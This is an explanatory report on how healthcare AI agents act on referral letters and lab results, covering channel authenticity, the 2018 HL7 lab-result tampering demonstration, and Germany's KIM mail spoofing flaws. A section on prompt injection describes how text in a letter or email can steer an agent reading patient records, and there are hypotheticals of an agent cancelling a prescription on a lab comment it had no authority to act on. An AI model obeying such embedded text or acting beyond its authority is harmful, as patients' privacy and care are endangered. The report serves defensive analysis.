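# Referral letters and laboratory results as triggers for healthcare AI agents: authenticity, tampering and clinician sign-off

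## How letters and results reach software that acts on them

A general practitioner (GP) refers a patient to a specialist by letter, a laboratory reports a blood test to the doctor who ordered it, and a hospital sends a summary when the patient goes home. The letters, test results and record updates that a care provider receives, whether from outside or from another department, are its inbound clinical data. Most of them end up in the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a provider keeps and acts on patients' records. Organisations that use software from Epic, the biggest EHR supplier to American hospitals, exchanged 9 billion records in a single year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

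For decades, senders of referral letters and laboratory results could assume that a person would read them. Fixed rules might sort the documents or flag an abnormal number, but a clerk, nurse or doctor usually decided what to do about them. Hospitals and practices have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, software built on a language model that can write text and also take actions in other systems, such as booking, coding or ordering. An agent can read a referral letter and book the appointment itself. The channels that deliver these documents have mostly not changed, and many give the receiver no proof of who sent a document or whether its contents are true.

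### A blood result and a referral letter

For example, a GP orders a routine potassium test through the EHR for a patient taking a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. A nurse draws the blood and labels the tube, and a courier takes it to the laboratory. An analyser measures the potassium and sends the result to the laboratory system, the database the laboratory uses to track its samples. In this example, the result is 6.8 millimoles per litre, which is above the normal range of roughly 3.5 to 5 and can disturb the rhythm of the heart.

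Once a scientist or an automatic rule has released the result, the laboratory system writes a message with the patient's identifiers, the order number, the test name, the value, the unit and a "high" flag. It sends the message to an interface engine, which routes messages between systems and translates their codes where they differ. The engine forwards the message to the GP's EHR, which matches it to a patient and an order, files the value and places an item in the GP's inbox. For a result like this one, the laboratory would normally telephone as well.

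The GP then interprets the result using what they know about the patient and the test. They may know that the patient's last five results were normal, that the patient seemed well yesterday, and that red blood cells that burst in the tube leak potassium and raise the reading. A sensible response might be to repeat the test and do a heart tracing the same day, keeping the drug on hold until the new result is in. The result has passed from the laboratory system through the interface engine and EHR to an inbox, where a reader sees it and acts on it. After the laboratory's own checks, the reader is the first to consider whether the number makes sense for this patient.

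An agent changes only the end of that path. The laboratory system, the engine and the EHR work as before, and the agent either handles the item in the GP's place or drafts something for the GP to use. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses an agent for drafting. When its clinicians review laboratory and imaging results in Epic's inbox, the In Basket, Epic's assistant Art drafts a plain-language note to the patient, which the clinician edits and sends. Memorial Hermann reports that clinicians have written more than 55,000 messages with Art's help. When they started from a draft, patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages, and each comment took nine seconds less on average. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for simpler results, which would explain some of the 32%. The time saved is modest, about 140 hours over all 55,000 messages, and is consistent with clinicians still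 reading what they send.

An agent with more freedom could order the repeat test, message the patient and mark the item as done. Its designers would then have to build in checks to address the doubts that the GP had about the number without being prompted.

A referral letter takes a messier route. When the same GP refers a patient with knee pain to an orthopaedic clinic, the letter is free text containing a history, a drug list, some findings and a request. It leaves the GP's EHR by secure mail or, very often in the United States, by fax, and the clinic's fax server stores it as an image in a shared inbox. At a careful clinic, a nurse or surgeon first checks the letters for anything urgent. A clerk then opens the image, types the patient's details into the clinic's EHR, checks the insurance, picks a surgeon and telephones the patient. *Assort Health Launches AI Agent to Automate End-to-End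 Referral Conversion* (Pennic, 2026) puts the usual delay before anyone contacts the patient at three to four days, but that figure comes from a company that sells an automated alternative.

With an agent, text-recognition software turns the image into characters, the language model picks out the name, the insurer and the complaint, and the agent writes them into the EHR and contacts the patient. No clerk has to open the letter. This is harder than handling the potassium result, which arrived in labelled fields and only reported a measurement. The model has to find the letter's meaning in its prose, and the letter is a request for the clinic to act.

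### What the channels prove

HL7 v2, a message format from the late 1980s, carries most results and admissions data between hospital systems. It probably carried the potassium result. Each message is lines of text, with vertical bars between the fields. The format's designers intended it for closed hospital networks, and an ordinary HL7 v2 message has no digital signature, a cryptographic mark that ties a message to a key holder and reveals later changes. A hospital can encrypt the connection, but the receiving system generally trusts a message because of the connection it arrived on.

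FHIR is the newer HL7 standard for reading and writing health records through web interfaces. It divides a record into units, such as a patient, an observation or a request for a service, which programs can read from a server or write to it. A program normally presents an access token that identifies the application and what it may do. FHIR can also record provenance, meaning who created or changed a piece of data, when and from what source, but the base standard makes this optional.

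Secure medical mail is encrypted and usually signed email for registered health organisations and professionals. Receivers have much better reason to trust it than ordinary email. What the signature proves about the human author depends on how carefully the service checked who was registering and what the signature covers.

A fax is a picture of a page sent over a telephone line or the internet. The sending machine's settings determine the name and number along the top, and the letterhead is just part of the picture, so none of these proves who sent it. A scanned PDF has much the same weakness, since it keeps the look of the original document but loses any link to the system that produced it. Text recognition then adds its own errors, and a misread digit in a dose or date of birth looks the same in the EHR as a correct one.

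### Origin, integrity, accuracy and authority

Whether a clinic can trust a letter involves several questions. *Origin* is who sent the message and whether the receiver can verify it. *Integrity* is whether the message arrived as it was sent. *Accuracy* is whether its contents are true of the patient. *Authority* is whether the sender, or the text itself, is entitled to cause the action that follows.

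The potassium result shows that a message can come from the stated sender and arrive intact but still be inaccurate. If the red cells burst in the tube, the laboratory could send a high result that arrives unaltered even though the patient's potassium is normal. A valid digital signature would not reveal the error. The same is true if the tube has another patient's label on it.

Now suppose the laboratory noticed the burst cells and added the comment "sample damaged, please repeat", but the interface engine cut it off because the next system had no room for it. The number still matches what the analyser measured, yet integrity has failed because the message lost the one line that would have kept the GP from acting on that number. Origin can also fail on its own, as when a patient brings in a printout from a hospital abroad and the result is accurate but the practice cannot trace it to its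 source.

Authority is the easiest property to overlook, because a human reader supplies it without noticing. Laboratories often add advice such as "suggest review of medication". A laboratory can give that advice but has no authority to stop the patient's drug, whereas the GP does. If an agent reads the comment and cancels the prescription, it acts without authority, even though the message was genuine, complete and correct.

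A digital signature helps establish a message's origin and integrity, but not its accuracy or authority. To check accuracy, someone has to compare the message with something outside it, such as earlier results, a fresh sample or the patient. To establish authority, the receiving organisation needs a rule about which senders may trigger which actions. Practices rarely wrote down such rules for incoming mail because the person opening it knew them.

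### Why a language model mixes information with instructions

Conventional software keeps data separate from commands. The programmer writes the commands in advance, and the data arrives in defined fields. A well-written EHR stores any text in the surname field of an HL7 v2 message as a surname. Programmers have sometimes failed to maintain this separation, notably by writing software that pasted users' text into database commands. Passing the text to the database separately from the command reliably prevents this error.

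No equally dependable fix exists for language models. A model receives the developer's rules, the clinic's instructions, the user's request and the full text of the referral letter as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the clinic's instructions more weight than sentences inside a document. Trained models tend to do this, often strongly, but training can't guarantee it because the same calculation runs over every token and any token can affect the output.

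Medical letters make this harder because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as "Please arrange an echocardiogram" or "Stop ramipril and recheck kidney function in two weeks." An agent that ignored them all would be useless for correspondence, but carrying them all out would mean treating the sender's requests as orders. The agent needs to judge which instructions have authority, and the text of the letter is a poor basis for that judgement.

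In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in material a model reads to change what the model decides or does. A false document can also mislead a model even if it contains no instructions, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

In *Prompt injection attacks*, an early warning for general practice, the British GP Richard Armitage (2025) imagined an agent with access to a patient's record that processes incoming letters, arranges investigations and schedules appointments with a GP or nurse. He drew on EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make the assistant disclose its user's private information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. Armitage feared the same kind of leak from a GP practice, which holds mental health notes and safeguarding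 information on thousands of patients.

EchoLeak was a flaw in an office product, and Armitage reported no case from a medical practice. His argument still applies because the same three elements are present: text from a stranger, a model that reads it, and access to private records. The only harm he described is disclosure, but the agent in his example also arranges tests and appointments. If text in a letter can alter what such an agent does, the patient's care is at risk as well as their privacy.

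### What is in use in late 2026

Referrals, an agent from the American company Assort Health, is the closest match to the orthopaedic clinic example above. It became generally available in August 2026. Pennic reports that it reads electronic faxes, scanned PDFs, EHR feeds and telephone calls, and applies rules for specialties such as orthopaedics and gastroenterology. It then contacts the patient by voice, text or email to book an appointment directly into the EHR. The company says this happens within an hour of the referral's arrival, and advertises that the software writes the details of each referral into the EHR with "no manual keying".

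Much of the booking therefore happens without anyone approving it first. Assort Health says the agent passes to staff only the cases that need clinical judgment or manual review, with the source information attached. The company says about 90% of referrals are automated from end to end at one early customer, the Center for Sports Medicine & Orthopaedics. If that is right, staff there handle around one referral in ten, and the software selects which ones from the same text it uses for booking. If a scan garbles the sentence about a patient's new leg weakness, the agent loses the detail that should have sent the letter to a nurse.

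Assort Health's co-chief executive Jon Wang said that in 50% of referrals the company's agent identifies a better-fit provider than the one the referral named, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Assort Health rolls out AI agent to automate referrals for specialty practices*. Wang presented this as a way to keep specialists from seeing the wrong patients, and it may well be, since GPs often name a specialist from habit. But "better-fit" is the vendor's own measure. Choosing who sees the patient is partly a clinical decision, even when the software treats it as scheduling, and a GP sometimes names a surgeon for a reason that isn't in the letter.

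Heidi, a company that began with software for writing up consultations, describes a different role for the person in its new version, Heidi II. The company says the software works across the four to six systems an outpatient practice typically runs, including the EHR, calendar, patient portal and email inbox. Pennic (2026), in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, lists the early uses as preparing charts for a day's clinic, auditing referral correspondence and searching a practice's patients for overdue tests. Clinicians can attach laboratory results and earlier visits for the agent to work from. According to the company, the agent makes a plan, carries out the steps and presents finished drafts for sign-off, meaning that a named clinician must approve an action before it takes effect.

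Sign-off on a finished draft is a safeguard against sending a bad letter, but a weaker one against an earlier misreading, because the clinician sees the conclusion and may never open the document behind it. Heidi II also offers "Routines", sequences of steps that run on a schedule across whole lists of patients, so one person may have many drafts to review at once. The safety figures that Heidi displays are for its listening software, where 97.5% of transcription errors carried low clinical risk. They do not measure how often the agent misreads a referral.

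Epic matters most because of its reach. In August 2026 it introduced Ergo Visit, a tool for outpatient appointments that compiles information from the EHR and elsewhere before the visit, then drafts notes and identifies issues for the clinician to review. Healthcare Dive's *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (2026) reports that four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana started using it on 3 August and that five physicians elsewhere were piloting it. Epic's record summaries are much more widespread, with over 300 organisations using them. Some summaries include notes from other health systems, and Fierce Healthcare reported that 68% of the users Epic surveyed said these highlighted patient information they would not otherwise have found. That is a good argument for the summaries, but it also means that clinicians may see those facts only in the summary and never in the other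 hospital's record.

Health systems can also build their own agents with Epic's Agent Factory, which early customers already have and Epic expects to release widely in 2027. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) calls the first ones autonomous, though most of them write summaries for a person to use. At Advocate Health, an agent condenses a patient's history, medications and progress notes for pharmacists who verify drug orders, and others automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. ECU Health in North Carolina uses one for nurses who handle transfers between hospitals. ECU Health says the agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) since launch. The first claim slightly weakens the second, because reviewing the chart is the surest way to find an invented statement.

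Epic is exploring agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays, as Diaz reported in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (2026). The agents are planned but not yet a product, and they would reduce the clinician's role in the visit. In Ergo Visit, approval adds almost no work because a clinician is in the room and has to finish the note anyway. If an agent ran a routine visit, someone would have to decide where approval belongs.

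Epic's agents can now read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications through a feature called Connectors, as Landi reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026). In 2027, Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its own software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. Antonia Papajani, an Epic manager, announced the plan in November but did not specify which clinical or administrative functions outside agents would reach, according to Deans (2026) in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*. In the same discussion, Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health pointed out that agents using the protocol are limited to whatever the EHR makes accessible. The protocol therefore standardizes how an agent sends a request but does not determine what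 the agent is entitled to do. Part of that decision falls to patients and health systems, who choose which applications connect to their information, according to Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development.

Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, expects patients to send their own agents to book appointments, and argues that health systems must either block them or build their own, as Bruce reported in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (2026). A patient's agent would read whatever the patient gave it and ask the clinic for a slot. Any approval would happen on the patient's side. The clinic would have to establish who the patient is and whether the patient gave the agent this task.

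The provider's own telephone agents are an easier case, because the provider chooses what they may do. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that Amazon's Connect Health now handles routine calls by itself, including scheduling and prescription requests. The service launched earlier in the year with patient verification built in.

### Paperwork before care decisions

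At the HLTH conference in Las Vegas on 16 November 2026, Syed Mohiuddin, head of healthcare at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that healthcare organizations should use AI now to "take that administrative burden off the table". He said AI was further from acting independently on a patient's behalf: "The gap from that to taking autonomous action has several steps". Developers would first have to establish that the information available to a system is sufficient and reliable, and test what the system does when a user pushes for a particular answer. He expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk. Deans (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* that Mohiuddin was giving his own view, not describing Anthropic's product plans.

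This order of work is hard to fault, and the products above broadly follow it, outside a few experiments such as Utah's prescribing pilots. But paperwork can be hard to tell from care. Writing up a consultation is plainly paperwork, and a clinician who was present can correct the note. Processing a referral settles which specialist a patient sees and how soon, though it looks like paperwork because clerks have always done it. For the patient with new leg weakness, the date of the appointment may matter more than anything the specialist later prescribes. Deans similarly distinguishes a reminder to follow up on a result that a clinician has already flagged from a referral that starts with a broad description of symptoms. Both reach the scheduling system as requests for a slot, but a clinician has already judged that the patient in the first case needs to be seen, whereas the agent may act on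 the referral before anyone has made that judgment.

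## Laboratory results changed in transit: the 2018 HL7 demonstration

*Pestilential Protocol* (Bland, Dameff and Tully, 2018), presented at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, showed that someone can change a laboratory result, such as a potassium level, on its way to the medical record. Maxwell Bland was a master's student in computer science at the University of California San Diego, Christian Dameff was an emergency physician there, and Jeffrey Tully was an anaesthesiologist at UC Davis. They built a test network of laboratory devices, computers and servers, separate from any working hospital. They ran blood and urine tests on it and altered the results between the laboratory system and the medical record.

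### Two false diagnoses

According to UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives at risk* (2018), the team altered one set of normal blood results to suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes in which the blood turns acidic. Doctors treat it with an insulin drip, which could put a healthy person into a coma or kill them. The team altered other normal results to show extremely low potassium, which doctors treat with intravenous potassium. This treatment can stop the heart of someone who doesn't need it. Dameff told Graham, a journalist writing for the computer company Dell, that the team could also change radiology results and allergy entries.

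The university acknowledged that the weaknesses were old. Anyone who can reach a message can corrupt a number in it, but the team added the clinical knowledge needed to choose false results that would lead a doctor to a particular treatment. Doctors diagnose ketoacidosis from several results that have to agree with one another, so software that only checks whether each value is possible would probably have accepted the false results.

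It is harder to say how far the false results would have got on a real ward, because the team tested machines, not doctors or nurses. Staff normally check the blood sugar of a patient on an insulin drip at the bedside about once an hour, and an early finger-prick test should show that something is wrong. The false potassium result is more worrying because doctors correct low potassium all the time, as Dameff pointed out, and the patient may look well. A careful doctor might ask for a second blood test, but its result would reach the record over the same connection as the first. A heart tracing would help, though a normal one does not rule out low potassium.

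The attack compromised only the integrity of the transmitted result. The sample came from the right patient and the analyser measured it correctly. The laboratory's own copy was still right, so a doctor who telephoned the laboratory would have heard the true value.

### What HL7 v2 leaves to others

HL7, the organisation that maintains the format, says on its page about privacy and security in version 2 that version 2.9 is "largely silent" on authentication and confidentiality and specifies no method of encryption. Version 2.9 supports an electronic signature for completing a patient's chart, but no general signature that ties health data to its source and prevents anyone from altering it afterwards. It does not define an audit trail, or a message for recording whether anyone validated the data where it originated. HL7 notes that this part of the standard has not changed since version 2.5.

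An EHR can check that a message has the right fields in the right order, but an altered message can also pass that check.

HL7's designers also assumed that the closed network would contain no malicious devices, according to the abstract of Black Hat's *Understanding HL7 2.x Standards, Pen Testing, and Defending HL7 2.x Messages* (2016). That was reasonable when a hospital's computers mostly exchanged data with each other. HL7 also avoided specifying protections because legal requirements differ between countries. Under the standard, implementers should follow their own country's requirements, and the sending and receiving applications should provide whatever protection the data needs. In practice, many applications have relied on the hospital's network for that protection, but the three researchers described networks that often had no authentication either.

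### Separate networks, encryption and certificates

In their white paper, which the laboratory trade publication Dark Daily quotes at length, the researchers recommended network separation as the most workable protection for hospitals with old equipment and tight budgets. The hospital puts its laboratory devices on their own part of the network and, ideally, lets each one communicate with only one server. Someone who takes over a computer at the reception desk then cannot reach the laboratory's traffic. Anyone who does get onto that part of the network can still alter the messages as easily as before. The researchers also warned that separation depends on an experienced IT professional, whom a small hospital may not have.

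A hospital can encrypt the connection if its equipment supports it, usually with TLS, which also protects online banking. TLS hides the contents from anyone in between and reveals changes made along the way. The researchers would have had much more difficulty altering the results if the connection in the test network had used TLS properly.

But TLS protects a message only within a single connection, and a laboratory result usually crosses at least two. The interface engine decrypts the message and sends it on over a new connection, so the result can be read and changed inside the engine. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes the same gap in the protocols AI agents use to exchange messages. In some of these protocols, partly trusted intermediaries can tamper with messages despite TLS, but signatures on the messages themselves make the tampering detectable.

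Encryption can also cause harm. It relies on certificates, digital identity documents that expire, and an expired certificate can cut the connection between two medical devices. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) strongly criticise hospital security, but they accept in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* that encrypting traffic inside a hospital may bring more risk than benefit. A missing potassium result can hurt a patient too, and hospitals probably lose results to technical faults far more often than to attackers.

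If the sending machine also has to present a certificate, the receiver can refuse any machine it does not recognise. This would stop a stranger's computer from posing as the laboratory. However, the certificate identifies only the machine, and it remains valid if an intruder takes control of the laboratory's machine.

A signature on each result would protect it for the whole journey. *Extensible Post Quantum Cryptography Based Authentication* (2025) explains, for medical device data, that a plain checksum (a short code calculated from the message) would not be enough, because anyone who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match. Creating a new signature requires the sender's private key. However, hospital interface engines are designed to change messages. Once an engine has translated a test code, the laboratory's signature no longer matches, even though the change was legitimate.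 The hospital would have to keep the signed original and compare the translated copy with it, and HL7 v2 offers no general way of doing so. The researchers hoped that FHIR would replace the old format, but FHIR also leaves encryption and signatures to those who implement it.

### Whether an attacker must already be inside

Hospitals can reasonably answer that many of them use HL7 only on their own network, so an attacker would have to break in before changing any results. An attacker who got in could make far more money by locking the hospital's files and demanding a ransom. Even UC San Diego thought attackers were more likely to alter the results of heads of state and celebrities than those of ordinary patients, though it added that a hostile state might use the method more widely.

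According to Graham, Dameff replied that the internal network is not safe from outsiders. He and Bland pointed to WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that struck 81 hospitals in the United Kingdom. Hospital networks are also very large. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which Bland praised for its security, had about 100 people working on security and 25,000 devices to protect.

Some HL7 servers can be reached from outside the hospital's network. Around 2015, Oleg Pianykh of Massachusetts General Hospital and Sampson Abiola of the Harvard Extension School scanned the internet's roughly 4 billion addresses and found 324 unprotected HL7 servers. A third were in the United States, according to Ridley's *Global survey uncovers HIS security risks*. Pianykh's earlier scan for medical image archives had found nearly 3,000.

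Brüggemann and colleagues repeated the exercise in October 2025 and found 917 HL7 services open to the internet. Only two offered encryption. Fourteen appeared to check the sender or receiver, and the other 903 had no authentication. Since version 2.6, HL7 v2 has had an optional segment for login credentials, but the team found no service that used it.

The two teams may have searched differently, so the rise from 324 to 917 does not show that the problem has grown. Not all 917 are hospital servers. The team that found them chose not to look at patient data, so it could not separate live systems from test systems or honeypots, the decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. When it wrote to the operators of exposed medical systems of all kinds, only 26 answered its questionnaire, and 13 of those volunteered that theirs was a honeypot. More than half of the machines with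 an open HL7 service also ran DICOM, the standard for medical images, which suggests that many belong to imaging departments rather than laboratories. The team will also have missed some servers, because it scanned from one place in Germany.

Few of these services seemed likely to hand over patient records. HL7 v2 mainly pushes new data into a system, so Brüggemann and colleagues worried more about someone changing records, and assumed this was possible on almost all of the services. They did not test this, for ethical reasons. The assumption is plausible for a service that does not check who sent a message, but a service that answers a message may not file the result it contains.

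Four weeks after the team warned the operators, the number of HL7 machines on the open internet had fallen by less than 4%.

One finding from the same study supports the hospitals. The team ran a honeypot for nine months, until August 2025, and recorded 3,425 requests aimed at medical images but none aimed at HL7 or FHIR. Attackers did not seem to be searching the internet for HL7 servers at that time. However, a decoy on the open internet cannot detect intruders already inside a hospital.

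### Break-ins through the interface engine

Mirth Connect, an interface engine made by the American company NextGen Healthcare, provides better evidence for Dameff's side. In 2018 the researchers had named it as an example of software that hospitals should keep up to date. On 20 May 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a Mirth Connect flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Critical NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation*. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker take control of the engine without a password. CISA's entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2023-43208*, set a deadline of 10 June 2024 to fix the flaw or stop using the product, and lists its use in ransomware campaigns as "Known".

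The internet-scanning company Censys counted 2,520 Mirth Connect login pages on the public internet in 2024. Its *State of Internet of Healthcare Things* also cites a Microsoft report that state-backed groups and ransomware gangs were using Mirth Connect flaws to enter networks. A login page does not prove that the engine behind it was vulnerable, and some organisations will already have installed the fix.

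In September 2026 CISA published a notice about three more flaws in the product. The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* rates them as high in severity. They affect versions up to 4.7.1, and NextGen has fixed them in 4.7.2, according to the copy of the notice in ThreatCluster's *Icsma 26 253 01*. An attacker could use them to steal data or stop the engine from working. With a login, an attacker could use one of them to reveal the stored passwords of the systems connected to the engine.

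Ransomware gangs want payment, and CISA's entry is not evidence that anyone has altered a blood test. It does weaken the argument that an attacker must get inside first, because at some hospitals attackers could enter through the engine that carried the results. Dameff seems to be right about access and the hospitals about motive. If so, the risk to an ordinary patient is low, but mainly because few people want to alter results. The systems' own protections contribute much less.

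### What American law requires

Dameff complained that hospital administrators hear "security" and think of HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, without seeing the danger to patients' health. HIPAA is best known for privacy, but its Security Rule also covers altered data. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires healthcare providers to protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction, verify the identity of anyone seeking access, and guard the information against unauthorised access while it crosses a network.

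The rule is much less firm about how to do this. It names two measures for data in transit, encryption "whenever deemed appropriate" and controls that would reveal an improper change. Both are "addressable", so a provider must consider them but may decide, with documented reasons, that they are not reasonable in its circumstances. It must then use an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists. A hospital may therefore be able to justify sending unencrypted HL7 v2 messages across a well-separated internal network. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) deliberately allowed this flexibility. It made many of the security features in its original proposal addressable when it completed the rule in 2003, and Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations* reproduces its explanation.

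In January 2025 HHS proposed removing most of this choice by making encryption and network separation compulsory, with limited exceptions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) calls the proposed requirements prescriptive and strict, and reports sharp criticism of them. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

HHS had expected to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. It now projects July 2027 and lists the proposal as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that this date is only a projection. The existing rule applies in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term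 Agenda* (2026). The proposed measures would have made the 2018 alteration considerably harder, but they would do less to protect a result inside an interface engine that an intruder already controls.

### When no doctor looks at the value

Tully told the conference that such attacks change what physicians do because physicians "trust technology implicitly" (Threatpost, 2018). The demonstration was meant to alarm doctors, and its premise was that a doctor would believe the results on screen. So it would be odd to treat a doctor's presence as a complete defence against a false result.

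A doctor can, however, examine the patient. Someone with severe ketoacidosis is usually visibly ill, often vomiting and breathing deeply, so an emergency physician who finds the patient sitting up and eating has good reason to withhold the insulin. A laboratory would also normally phone about results this abnormal, but in the demonstration its own system still showed normal values, so the staff would have had no reason to call. An experienced doctor might find it strange that no call came.

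An agent that works only from the record has neither clue unless its designers provide it. They could have the agent compare each result with the patient's earlier ones, which would often expose a sudden false change. But real emergencies also produce sudden changes, and the agent could not tell the two apart from this comparison alone. It needs confirmation that has not passed through the same connection, such as a call to the laboratory or a reading from a bedside device. For the most dangerous values this should add little work, since laboratories already telephone about them.

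The harm also depends on what the agent is allowed to do next. If it drafts a message about the result, as Art does at Memorial Hermann, a clinician still sees the number before anything happens. If it orders a repeat test, a false value leads to an unnecessary blood draw and some worry for the patient. If it ordered intravenous potassium by itself, it would bypass the one person whose job is to decide whether the result makes sense. A pharmacist and a nurse would normally still check the order, but they would check it against the same false potassium level that prompted it.

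## Signed doctors' letters with a false sender: Germany's KIM mail

A digital signature on each result could have exposed the changes that Bland, Dameff and Tully made to their laboratory data. Germany already has a national mail system that signs every message, called KIM (*Kommunikation im Medizinwesen*, or communication in medicine). German practices, hospitals, pharmacies and health insurers use it to exchange doctors' letters, sick notes and laboratory results, and its history is a good test of how much a signature proves in daily use.

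KIM started in 2021 and runs inside the telematics infrastructure, a closed network for German healthcare. The national agency gematik specifies how it works. Gematik's *KIM* (2024), a presentation for practice staff, reports about 182,600 installations at roughly 152,000 sites, almost half of them doctors' practices. Sick notes make up most of the traffic, and their number rose from about 62 million in 2022 to 116 million in 2023. Saatjohann, Ising and Schinzel's *KIM*, the first academic analysis of the system, puts the total at over 215 million messages by autumn 2023. The total has since reached one billion, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *Eine Milliarde KIM-Nachrichten verschickt*.

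### From the directory to the patient's file

To send a letter, a doctor first looks up the recipient in a central directory, which holds every participant's KIM address and certificate. When the doctor presses send, a program called the client module signs the message and encrypts it so that only the recipient can read it. A mail service inside the closed network then carries the message. The recipient's client module decrypts it, checks the signature and passes the letter to the practice's software.

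Users see very little of this. KIM's designers wanted security to work in the background without any action from the user, according to the abstract of a 2025 talk that Calendify reproduces. That was sensible, because a busy receptionist won't inspect certificates. But if the module skips a check, probably nobody else will make it.

According to gematik, most practice systems automatically assign an incoming letter to the right patient, and staff can assign it by hand if that fails. A letter can therefore reach a patient's file before anyone has read it, even at a practice without an AI agent.

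A doctor's letter sent through KIM can have two signatures. The client module signs the whole message, and the doctor can separately sign the letter inside it with a personal health professional card. The doctor's signature has the same standing as a handwritten one, as gematik (2020) explained in a brochure. The agency also promised there that KIM would check participants' identities at registration, so that recipients could always tell who had sent a message. It repeated the promise in a 2024 presentation comparing KIM with ordinary email, which offers no reliable information about the sender.

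### Who really sent the message

Christoph Saatjohann, a professor of medical IT security at Münster University of Applied Sciences, showed in December 2025 that KIM had not kept this promise. He presented his findings at 39C3, the annual Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. According to heise online's *39C3*, checks on the sender's identity had failed at registration, at a mail server and in the recipient's software.

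Saatjohann easily created a KIM address under a false name because nobody checked at registration whether the name was plausible. This kind of fault is hard to detect later. If the receiving software compares the signature with the address, the two may match even though the name is false, because the signer controls the account. False identities are also at issue on American record networks.

The mail server fault was at T-Systems, a German IT company that operates part of KIM. For a time its server did not check the sender field, so a message could appear to come from anyone, including the Federal Ministry of Health. When Saatjohann and two colleagues tested a T-Systems mailbox for their earlier analysis, the service rejected every sender address that did not belong to the logged-in user. In January 2023 gematik made this check an explicit requirement, so the later fault seems to have violated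 an existing rule. Recipients could not have seen that the server had stopped checking.

The recipient's client module should have been another safeguard. It checked that the message was signed with a valid key from the telematics infrastructure, but not that the key belonged to the stated sender. Saatjohann could therefore sign messages with any such key without triggering a warning.

A valid KIM signature still showed that a key from the closed network had signed the message and that nobody had changed it since, but it did not reliably show who had sent it. *Unsichere Ärztepost*, a German news report on the findings, compares such a message to a sealed letter. The seal was unbroken, but the receiving software did not check whether it belonged to the right doctor. Investigators might be able to trace a false message through the key that signed it, but that would be little help to a practice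 that had already changed a patient's treatment.

Saatjohann also found faults unrelated to the sender's name. Under certain conditions, an attacker could read encrypted messages. Badly formed messages could crash the client module and stop a practice from receiving mail, which may harm a patient waiting for a result as much as a forged letter would. This kind of blockage happened at a practice where Saatjohann is allowed to run experiments at weekends, and he had to clear it himself so that the practice could work again on Monday.

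### A warning the sender could hide

Before the 2025 findings, Saatjohann, Ising and Schinzel examined KIM's specification and the T-Systems client module at a dental practice with about 20 staff. They rated the cryptography very highly but found a weakness in how the module reported the result of its signature check to users.

At the time, gematik's rules required the client module to deliver a message even if its signature was invalid. The module added a warning below the sender's words, in the same body of text. The researchers showed that a sender could make a message with an invalid signature look correctly signed. An attached report still gave the true result of the signature check, but the researchers expected staff to rely almost entirely on the line under the message, and medical staff they spoke to informally agreed.

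They reported the fault in February 2022. In September gematik changed the rules, and the client module must now discard any message with an invalid or missing signature and deliver only an error notice. The new rule is better because it doesn't depend on a busy person noticing a warning.

Under the old design, a sender who could imitate the notice could also have misled an AI agent, because the agent's language model would have read the notice and the letter together. An agent should receive the result of a signature check as separate data that the sender cannot write. It also needs the key holder's name, because "signature valid" would have been true of Saatjohann's messages too.

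### Replies and repairs

Gematik reacted quickly to Saatjohann's reports, according to heise online. In mid-November 2025, before the talk, it released urgent fixes for the client modules and stricter certificate checks. T-Systems did not reply to him. He said the company had repaired its faults silently, without documenting the changes. A practice therefore has no good way to work out when the sender check was missing or which older messages to recheck.

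The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told German media that only someone with technical expertise could exploit the flaws and that an immediate risk to patients was unlikely. There are good reasons to agree about the risk, since KIM is closed to the general public and a doctor who receives a strange letter can telephone its supposed author. The need for expertise is less reassuring, because one skilled person can write a program that many others can use.

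Saatjohann was more worried about people's trust in KIM. A receptionist might be suspicious of a message from the Ministry of Health in an ordinary inbox, but the same message in KIM looks official because the system is supposed to keep impostors out. He warned that this would make it an ideal basis for phishing, in which a sender poses as someone else to get the reader to open a file or give away a password.

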